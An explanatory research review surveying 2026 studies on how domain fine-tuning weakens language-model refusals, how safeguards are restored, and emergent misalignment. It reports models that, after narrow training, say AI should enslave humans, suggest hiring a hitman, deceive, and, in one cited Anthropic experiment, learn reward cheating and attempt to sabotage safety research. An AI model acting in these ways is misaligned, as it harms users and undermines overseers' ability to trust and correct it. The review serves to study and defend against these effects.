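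A model's size and release date made a clearer difference. Among open-weight models, each standard deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a violation rate about 10 percentage points lower, and each standard deviation increase in release date with a rate 13 points lower. This can put specialised models at a disadvantage whatever their training data. All 14 medical models were based on Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 3, while the general models in the study included the newer Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. A hospital that chooses a medical model may therefore get an older one.

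Privacy rules often make it difficult for hospitals to send patient data to an outside company, so many need an open-weight model they can run themselves. In the study, however, the median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models, compared with 23.7% for proprietary ones.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. Some of the instructions are ambiguous. For example, a doctor might well give the instruction to immediately increase the oxygen supply on a life support machine. Such instructions would probably raise the violation rates of a medical model and its general counterpart by similar amounts.

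Nakao and Takemoto gave each model a single direct instruction, but people can also work up to a harmful request gradually. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on three-turn conversations in Japanese that pushed towards breaking one of 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines. Two AI judges scored each response from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest. Across all models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third.

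Two of the medical models were fine-tuned from Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 models, and both were less safe than the originals. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, while its medical version, II-Medical-8B, scored 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the general model scored 6.40 and the medical version 4.85. Larger models were safer in every family Liu and colleagues compared, but here fine-tuning lowered the score by more than the extra size raised it, so the 32-billion-parameter medical model scored lower than the general model a quarter of its size.

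Random errors in the judging are unlikely to explain these differences, because each model's average covers about 7,000 responses and such errors should mostly cancel out. When people scored 327 of the responses, their scores differed from the judges' by 1.5 points on average but correlated strongly with them (0.80 out of a maximum of 1). Japanese doesn't seem to be the cause either, since all six medical models in the study did worse on an equivalent English test. A more serious limitation is that both II-Medical models come from the same developer. The comparison shows that this developer's training weakened the models' safeguards, but other medical training could have a different effect.

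### Small models in healthcare, law and finance

Small models are attractive to clinics and law firms because they are cheap to run and easy to fine-tune on ordinary hardware. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters for healthcare, law and finance. The experiment used two versions of the data, four training methods and three random seeds, for a total of 216 runs.

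Paramkusham gave every model 200 harmful requests and counted how many it didn't refuse. He also used TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to true answers when a question invites a common misconception. The table shows the results of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on unaltered data for the two models that had learned to refuse.

| | Original | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
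| Gemma-2 2B: harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B: harmful requests not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B: truthfulness score | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B: truthfulness score | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |

Refusals weakened modestly in all six cases. Paramkusham also trained the models on data containing misleading statements, but this made no consistent difference. Across both versions of the data, the share of harmful requests that Llama and Gemma didn't refuse rose in 11 of 12 cases, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Truthfulness changed less predictably. Legal and financial training made Llama slightly more truthful, while financial training made Gemma clearly less so. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the harmful requests even before fine-tuning.

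Paramkusham first reported that Llama, after legal training, did not refuse 70.2% of the harmful requests, but the correct figure was 10.2%. His scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" and recognised only straight apostrophes. After the training, Llama often wrote its refusals with curly ones, so the program counted them as compliance. The corrected scores still count every response without a refusal phrase as a failure, even if it is nonsense, so they may overstate how much harmful help the models gave.

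### Whether specialised models are safer by default

These results are mixed, but they show that a developer who fine-tunes a model for a domain and does nothing else about safety can't count on the model becoming safer. In the robot study, only half of the medical models were safer than their general counterparts. Both medical versions of Qwen3 were less safe, and the small models usually became a little less likely to refuse. UltraMedical was safer than the general model it came from, but an operator can't tell from the label "medical" whether a new model will resemble UltraMedical or Meditron3.

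Legal training hardly affected refusals in Paramkusham's experiment, so fine-tuning doesn't always ruin a model's safeguards either. An operator has to test each model after fine-tuning and should use more than one measure, since the same training can make a model more truthful and slightly less likely to refuse. Refusal tests also may not reveal emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour in unrelated areas after training on a narrow task.

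If an operator blocks every question outside finance, a financial assistant doesn't need to refuse questions about explosives itself, as long as the block holds. But the block would still let through harmful requests about finance. Chhabra and colleagues collected 142 such requests and gave them to a finance version of Google's Gemma 2, which complied with 71.8% of them.

### Ways to protect or restore safeguards

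The simplest remedy is to tell the model to behave responsibly. Nakao and Takemoto added such a reminder for the 17 models with the highest violation rates, and the average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made the smaller MedGemma refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7%.

Additional safety training can also fail. Paramkusham tried three methods, all using a public collection of preferred and rejected answers, and none reduced the number of harmful requests that the two safety-trained models failed to refuse:

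- **Preference optimisation** trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It had almost no effect, and the training records suggest why. The loss stayed at about 0.693, or $\ln 2$, which is its value when a model has learned no preference between the answers.
- **Safety replay** mixes preferred answers from the collection into the domain data. On average, the share of harmful requests that the models didn't refuse rose by a further 9.6 percentage points. The results were also erratic. In three runs of Gemma on financial data that differed only in their random seed, the share was 2%, 15% and 69.5%.
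- **Merging** adds a separately trained safety adapter to the domain adapter at half strength. This barely changed refusals, but it lowered Gemma's truthfulness score by another 3.8 points.

The safety data were probably part of the problem for replay and merging. Most of the preferred answers in the collection are helpful replies to ordinary requests, and few are refusals. Training on them mostly taught the model to comply. When Paramkusham applied the safety adapter alone to the original Gemma, the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%.

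**Regularisation during training** keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original. If the constraint is too weak it doesn't protect refusals, and if it is too strong the model can't learn the new task. Goel and colleagues therefore vary its strength according to how risky each batch of training examples looks. They minimise

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8s,$$

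where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original's. The risk score $s$ runs from 0 to 1. It comes either from a second language model that judges responses or from a simple classifier that reads the original model's internal signals. When $s$ is 0, the constraint has a weight of only 0.1, and the model is mostly free to learn the task. When $s$ is 1, the weight is 0.9, and the model stays close to the original.

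The adaptive constraint works well when some of the training data are harmful. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models on everyday instructions mixed with 1% harmful examples. The models complied with 70% to 93% of the harmful test instructions after ordinary fine-tuning, and with 3% to 5% after fine-tuning with the adaptive constraint.

The benefit was less consistent after training on harmless maths problems. Compliance fell from 12.3% to 2.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 29% to 19% for Phi-3.5-mini and from 14% to 13.3% for the smaller Qwen model. The method is designed to catch dangerous examples, but harmless ones can also do damage during domain training. The benefit was probably less consistent here because maths problems look safe, which keeps the risk score low and the constraint weak.

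The adaptive constraint has fairly small drawbacks. All five models did better at maths with it than after ordinary fine-tuning, although four were still worse than the originals. Training took 17.5% longer with the language-model judge, while the classifier added no time. Peak memory roughly doubled, but storing the original model's outputs in advance reduced the increase to between 5% and 25%. Goel and colleagues estimate that storing these outputs takes about 74 gigabytes for just 300 long examples.

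**Restoration afterwards** suits an operator who has downloaded a model that someone else fine-tuned. Chhabra and colleagues' method, SPECTRA, edits the finished model's weights without any further training. It takes the refusal direction $r$ from the original general model and changes a weight matrix $W$ in the fine-tuned one to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W.$$

The edit changes the layer's output from $h$ to $h + \alpha(r^\top \Pi h)\,r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and the matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the output that is most active when the model processes harmful requests. The value of $r^\top \Pi h$ should be large for a harmful request, which pushes the model strongly towards refusing, and close to zero for a harmless one, which leaves the response almost unchanged.

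Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. After the edit, the finance version of Gemma 2 complied with 7.0% of harmful finance requests, down from 71.8%. Compliance with harmful requests in the model's own domain fell from 28.8% to 11.6% for a medical version of Llama 2, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% for a finance version. The comparison doesn't include how often the models complied with these requests before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of each improvement restored refusals that fine-tuning had weakened.

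The finance version of Gemma 2 improved the most but also had the largest side effects. Its score on a test of yes-or-no questions fell from 91% to 86%, and its refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 1.3 percentage points. The other versions' false refusal rates hardly changed. The researchers adjusted the strength of the edit for each model and tested only older models with 7 or 9 billion parameters. An operator needs the weights of both the fine-tuned model and the original to make the edit.

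**Steering at the time of use** corrects the model as it writes, without changing its weights. In CREST, a method from Gan and colleagues, the specialised model first writes a short opening (up to 15 words or parts of words in their tests). CREST then checks whether the model's internal signals resemble those that precede an unsafe response. If they do, it uses a general model with stronger safeguards to work out a safer direction, and adds that direction to the specialised model's signals for the next 50 words or so. The specialised model then finishes the answer without steering.

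Earlier methods let the general model directly influence the choice of words, which can ruin the specialised model's output. In one test, the accuracy of the maths model Mathstral fell from 79% to 27.7% because it often reached the right answer but kept writing under the general model's influence, and the scoring program picked up a later, wrong number. CREST avoids this by changing internal signals only briefly, so the specialised model still controls when the answer ends.

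The measured gains from CREST were modest. The share of insecure programs from a specialised coding model fell from 18% to 14%, and the share of safe responses from Mathstral rose from 92% to 96%. CREST had almost no effect on coding, maths or medical skill. Responses took 1.3 times as long, compared with 2.8 and 7 times for two of the earlier methods. Gan and colleagues didn't test the general models that the specialised models came from, so specialisation may not have caused all of the original weaknesses.

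The medical model tested with CREST, a 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma 1.5, refused 99% of unsafe patient questions without any steering, so CREST had little to fix. But an earlier MedGemma of the same size did much worse in Liu and colleagues' Japanese conversations, where it avoided the lowest safety scores on all three turns only 26% of the time. The two versions may differ in safety, but an operator who tested only direct questions could easily miss a weakness that appears when a user persists.

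## How training on one task changes behaviour on others

Weakened refusals matter mainly when somebody makes a harmful request, but emergent misalignment can also affect people who ask innocent questions unrelated to the training. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that revealed it.

### The insecure-code experiment

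Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 6,000 artificial coding tasks. The requests were ordinary and never mentioned security. Every answer was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code also lets everyone with access to the computer alter the copy. After this training, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks, as expected.

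Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o itself judged how harmful each answer was, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans. In one of their examples, a user says they have had enough of their husband, and the model suggests hiring a hitman.

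The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. But the eight questions were selected, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching. That model didn't become broadly misaligned either.

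The insecure-code model usually still refused explicit harmful requests, so refusal tests alone could miss the problem. Other researchers have produced the same effect, at rates of up to 40%, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports.

### A persona the model already had

Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, favoured an explanation based on personas. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and later training teaches it to play a helpful assistant. Pretraining text contains few characters who are honest about everything except Python code. Generally malicious characters are much more familiar, so the model may fit the insecure code more easily by turning the assistant into one.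 Evans added that nobody has a full explanation yet.

If he is right, the persona should exist inside the model before fine-tuning, and researchers should be able to raise or lower misalignment by changing it. Nadaf looked for it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by giving the model the same text twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's internal signals therefore reflected who was supposed to be speaking. These differences were similar in four unrelated domains, including code, and Nadaf combined them into a single persona component.

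After fine-tuning on bad advice, the model normally gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf blocked the persona component throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to zero. Blocking a random component with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona component to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These results are striking, but they come from one model. Blocking the component also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it had no narrow lesson to carry over to other tasks. When Nadaf blocked the component only after fine-tuning, about a third of the misalignment disappeared, so something else probably contributes too.

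*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar components in four open-weight models, including some related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single component raised misalignment to as much as 62% in models that had been behaving well. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these components, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories themselves didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from them did, apparently because the villains' words then appeared as the assistant's answers.

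*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the idea that the model switches to a generally evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They used the original model's internal signals to measure how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data. Prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the answer to any single prompt is probably harder to predict.

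When Li and colleagues told unmodified models to act evil, distance had almost no effect on average. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from adopting an evil persona. But the effect varied widely among the four models they compared. In Olmo, the instruction to act evil gave about the same correlation (−0.66) as fine-tuning did (−0.65). Fine-tuning might still strengthen a persona, but mostly for prompts that resemble the training data.

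The more damaging finding for the persona explanation is that different datasets can change a model's internal signals in different ways. In Olmo, medical and financial advice shifted these signals in similar directions, but the shift from insecure code had almost nothing in common with the medical one. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. A developer who tried to delete the same "evil" component from every fine-tuned model could therefore make some of them more misaligned.

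### The intent behind the answers

Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. Secretly adding a flaw to a trusting user's program is malicious, but giving the same program to a teacher who asked for it is not. If so, identical answers should have different effects in different contexts, as they did in the control experiment.

Nadaf got a mixed result with the same two kinds of data. In the first training step, insecure code pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the same code presented with an educational purpose. After 375 steps, though, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational ones. This makes it uncertain whether stating a legitimate purpose protects other models, though such low rates in one small model don't refute the result for GPT-4o.

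Misalignment can also appear when none of the training answers shows bad intent. Evans described to Qureshi a model that his team fine-tuned on 90 biographical facts, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer. Each fact was harmless, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, which the team had left out of the data. This fits the persona explanation better, in which intent is just one of the clues that point to a character. A company that vets its training data one example at a time could miss this problem.

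### The training process

Some researchers look for the cause in fine-tuning itself. New training may overwrite what the model learned in safety training, and behaviour from pretraining may then return. Alternatively, training may reach a broadly harmful set of weights more easily than one that is harmful only in a narrow domain. In either case, misalignment should grow as the model learns the narrow data more thoroughly.

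In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most of their tests, misalignment rose as the training error fell. They also looked for a way for a model to learn the data without becoming misaligned. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the weight adjustments changed during training. No run learned the advice as well as the others while staying clearly better aligned.

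Forgetting safety training can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues also produced misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained, so it had no safety training to forget. The model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a web program, which makes the exact rate of misalignment hard to interpret. But versions trained on secure code didn't show the same misalignment.

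The three explanations are compatible. A persona could make the broadly harmful solution easy to reach, and apparent intent could affect which persona training strengthens. The explanations are difficult to test against each other because researchers have used different models, data and measures.

### Measuring the spread

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called EMERGE to make such comparisons possible. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and help with weapons of mass destruction. The 3,202 test items exclude anything from the domain of the training data. For example, a request for malware doesn't count against a model trained on insecure code.

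For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on the same prompts with good answers. Misbehaviour hardly increased in these controls, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself can explain the main results.

EMERGE measures how much of the available room for misbehaviour a model has used up. If $r_0$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r_1$ is the rate afterwards, the shift is

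$$\Delta = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{1 - r_0}.$$

Suppose a model deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards. The rate has risen by 20 percentage points out of a possible 50, so the shift is 0.4. A rise from 10% to 30% is also 20 points, but out of a possible 90, so the shift is about 0.22. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time.

The table shows each model's results, averaged over the datasets. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

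| Model | Average shift | Deception shift | Change in ability | Change in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
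| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Model size had no clear relation to how far a model shifted. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, shifted least, which might mean that recent models resist the effect better. Domingues and colleagues are cautious about this, especially for Qwen3.8-27B, because the fine-tuning may have had less influence on that model. They used LoRA, and its adapters reached the attention parts of only 16 of the model's 64 layers. The other 48 layers combine information from different words by another mechanism, which the adapters did not modify.

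The researchers also ran each combination of model and dataset only once, with a single random seed, so their error margins cover the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs. Some of the bad answers behind Ministral's high score may be plain mistakes, because the model also lost some of its general ability.

EMERGE also shows that a single misalignment rate can miss large differences in behaviour. The models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on average on the original eight questions, but their discrimination had increased by 0.18 on EMERGE's scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. An operator choosing a model for legal advice might tolerate some rudeness but no deception, and would need a separate score for each.

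### How much depends on the form of the data

The most sceptical study of emergent misalignment, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), still reproduced it. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model, which even stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

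This apparent cure depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice could make the model misaligned again. Answer length does not explain the original misalignment, however. The researchers also did not find a sudden internal change that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They studied only one model, but their result is a good reason to distrust claims that a little corrective training solves the problem.

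The format of the training data can matter as much as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and turned insecure code into conversations. Across their models and datasets, changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

The format of a test also affects how much misalignment appears. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it generate number sequences, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. The sequences often included numbers such as 666. The fine-tuned model was most misaligned when the test questions had the same structure as the training data. The insecure-code models also gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply as Python code.

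Even meaningless changes to a question can affect how harmful a model's answers are. When Li and colleagues added a few random words or word fragments to the end of a question, the average harm score for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Anyone testing a fine-tuned model should therefore try many wordings, including some in the format that the product will use. A legal assistant that fills in templates might behave differently in a template than in an ordinary chat.

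### Good behaviour can spread too

Narrow training can also improve behaviour elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained two versions of a model by reinforcement learning, with equal computing power. For one version, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations about health, and rewarded good conduct such as honesty and caution. That version did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. It scored 0.400 on a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.136 for the other version, where 1 is the best score.

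The reward seems to have made the difference. A related experiment used conversations from 12 domains, including law and education. Rewarding good conduct in them led to significant gains on 7 of 10 tests, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations led to no significant gain on any.

Training on conversations from 12 domains made the model refuse more everyday requests (2.7%, up from 1.5%). It also refused more often on the alignment tests, but that doesn't explain its higher scores. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the questions that both models had answered, the model with the new training still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

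The model also seemed better protected against later harmful training. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning. However, the comparison model had skipped the whole reinforcement learning stage, so a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might offer similar protection.

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a comparable effect in a much smaller model. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests, then fine-tuned copies on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least successful copy gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often across all categories. Copies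 trained on every category did better still.

This transfer is less surprising than the one from insecure code to marriage advice, because a model that learns to refuse to help with harassment has learned much of what it needs to refuse other harmful requests. The researchers had written the safety examples according to different ethical theories, and this also affected the models' later responses. Models whose examples followed consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, agreed more with utilitarian statements, and models whose examples followed duty-based ethics agreed more with statements about moral rules.

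Evans also expects good behaviour to spread, but he told Qureshi that developers can't rely on it in the same way. A model can be misaligned in countless ways, nearly all of them bad, whereas developers want one particular kind of good behaviour almost every time. If a billion people use a model, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misbehaviour would affect a great many people.

### Predicting what will spread

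In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers could forecast the side effects of training, using 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They fine-tuned four models on one value at a time and measured how the training changed the models' support for the others. The tests used 11,188 scenarios in which two values favoured different actions.

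The researchers then tried to predict these changes from the models as they were before the training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted the changes (correlation 0.05). Comparing the model's internal signals when it acted on each value worked much better (0.45). A method that treats the effect of value A on value B as equal to the effect of B on A could have scored at most about 0.89.

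A correlation of 0.45 could help a developer decide which side effects to test for first, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Forecasts of which questions will draw misaligned answers are somewhat more advanced. Zhang and colleagues used internal signals recorded before fine-tuning to explain between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions. Li and colleagues' distance measure serves the same purpose. A developer could use either method to pick test questions, but neither is accurate enough to replace the tests.

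### Acemoglu's conjecture

Acemoglu suspects that each round of reinforcement learning on a measurable target distorts a general model's behaviour elsewhere. These experiments support part of that idea by showing that training a model on a narrow dataset can change its behaviour more broadly. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic experiment that matches his scenario most closely. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including by attempting to sabotage safety research.

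But the researchers had supplied both the knowledge and the loopholes. The experiment shows what can happen when a target rewards cheating, but it doesn't show that every measurable target does. Most of the other experiments don't use reinforcement learning. They train models on wrong, harmful or malicious answers, whereas a company that specialises a model normally uses answers it believes to be good.

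Training on good answers gives much more reassuring results. Secure code didn't cause broad misalignment in GPT-4o, and EMERGE's matched controls barely changed. Nadaf also trained a model on a mixture of four domains, and it gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time with bad data but only 1.0% with harmless data. In that test, at least, training on several domains wasn't enough by itself to misalign the model.

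Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers people had posted to a chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers caused the most misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. This may be related to the way harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Ordinary specialisation can therefore have side effects, but these results don't suggest that it usually corrupts a model.

Acemoglu's proposal to keep each model to a clear domain would only partly protect users. If flawed legal training made a model misaligned on everything except law, restricting it to legal work could keep users from encountering most of the misalignment. But Li and colleagues found the most harm on prompts close to the training data, and those are mostly what a restricted model receives.

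Evans told Qureshi that fine-tuning can make a model behave badly only on certain topics. His team fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with seafood also included something poisonous. The model then gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. A general safety test would probably have missed this, and the model would have been most harmful as a shipping company's assistant.

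The OpenAI health experiment also does not fully fit Acemoglu's diagnosis. It used the kind of training he fears, reinforcement learning with a measurable score in a single domain, yet behaviour in other domains mostly improved. What the developer rewards may therefore matter more than how many domains the training covers. A company that rewards a legal model only for winning arguments could still teach it to mislead people.

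## Whether broad knowledge helps a model understand its user

A specialised model can have too little knowledge to understand its users, even if the company that specialised it rewarded all the right behaviour. People leave most of the conditions of a request unsaid, because they take them for granted or haven't thought of them. The model often needs knowledge from outside the task to fill them in.

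### One request and its unstated conditions

Suppose the owner of a small British software company asks a model to "draft a one-year contract for our freelance designer". The request specifies the type of document and how long the contract will last, but little else.

The right copyright terms for the contract depend on the client's business. In Britain, a freelancer normally keeps the copyright in their work unless they sign it over. If the client sells the designs to its own customers, a contract that doesn't transfer the copyright could leave it selling something it doesn't own. If the designer only makes posters for the client's office, permission to use them would be enough and would probably cost less.

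The client's tax position may matter even more. If the designer works fixed hours under the owner's direction and can't send a substitute, the tax authority may treat the arrangement as employment and charge the company for unpaid tax. Careful wording won't prevent this if the work looks like employment in practice, so the most useful response might be a warning against using a freelance contract.

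The parties' relationship affects the contract's tone and penalties. A strict ban on working for competitors may be sensible for a stranger who will see unreleased products. If the designer is an old friend who has worked for years without a written contract, the same clause could end both the friendship and the design work.

A model trained only on contracts would have seen all these clauses many times, but it would be less likely to have learned what software companies sell, how tax inspectors think or how friends take offence. Small gaps in knowledge add up. If ten unstated conditions matter and a model has an independent 90% chance of filling in each one correctly, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). With a 98% chance for each, that rises to about 82%.

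This objection applies mainly to models trained from scratch on one domain or cut down to it. A legal assistant fine-tuned from a general model probably still knows a good deal about tax. But if its operator has told it to discuss only contracts, it may not mention a tax problem.

Broad knowledge doesn't include the facts of a particular case. A general model may know that working hours affect tax without knowing how many hours this designer works. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the answer. General knowledge mostly helps the model recognise which missing facts are worth asking about, such as the owner's view on copyright, which the owner may not form until asked.

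A narrow product can get some of this benefit without a broad model. A company that sells only freelance contracts can pay a tax lawyer once to write five good questions, then ask every customer those questions. This works for the situations the lawyer foresaw, and freelance contracts are common enough that a good lawyer would foresee most of them.

### The case for specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) makes the opposing case that researchers should stop aiming for general intelligence and build systems that learn particular important tasks quickly and then do them better than people.

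Their first argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single method of learning or optimisation works best for every problem. Suppose a program sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for four of them, and the rule "switch to the other digit" is right for the other four. Averaged over all eight, no rule does better than a coin toss. A rule can do better only if some sequences are more common than others and the rule is right for the common ones.

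Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to object to definitions of general intelligence that include anything a computer could possibly do. The objection is fair against those definitions but weaker against the general models people use, because the theorem averages over every conceivable problem, including endless random ones that nobody wants solved. Contracts, tax rules and business emails all come from the same society and mostly describe the same things, so one set of assumptions could suit all of them.

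The second argument is that a model has limited capacity, and tasks compete for it. An adjustment that improves one task can make another worse, which researchers call negative transfer. Some large models avoid part of this competition by sending each input to only some of their parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues see as specialisation inside an apparently general system. They also accept that training on one task can improve another when the two share an underlying structure. Michaud and colleagues' puzzle, which networks learned only if they were also trained on simpler versions, is an extreme case.

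Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold. Its developers designed the model, the training and the tests around predicting protein structures, which made the predictions far more accurate. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry to do worse on proteins than a specialist would, unless it developed specialised parts of its own.

AlphaFold is nearly an ideal case for specialisation because a request to it contains almost all the relevant information. The user supplies a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and wants to know the protein's shape, which doesn't depend on the user's business or friendships. The contract request is at the other extreme, so success with proteins is weak evidence that a specialised model could handle it.

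The paper's argument is also about performance. Goldfeder and colleagues don't compare how well specialised and general models match their users' intentions, so the paper can't establish that specialised models are better aligned. A model can perform well without doing what its user intends, for example by drafting a flawless employment contract for a business owner who needed a freelance one.

Their proposal also depends on broad knowledge. They write that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires generic knowledge, and they want systems to acquire it from large amounts of unlabelled data, much as language models do in pretraining. But they oppose asking one system to be best at everything.

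### Specialists and general models on the same work

Comparisons on professional work don't show a reliable advantage for specialised models. In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared medical language models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model. With three worked examples before each medical question, the medical version was clearly better in 12.1% of comparisons, clearly worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest.

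A newer specialised model did slightly better than a general one. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences, scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. The general GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%.

Protein design is a harder test for general models because specialised systems have dominated it. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code. In the main laboratory experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. The model wrote code that generated shapes for the new proteins.

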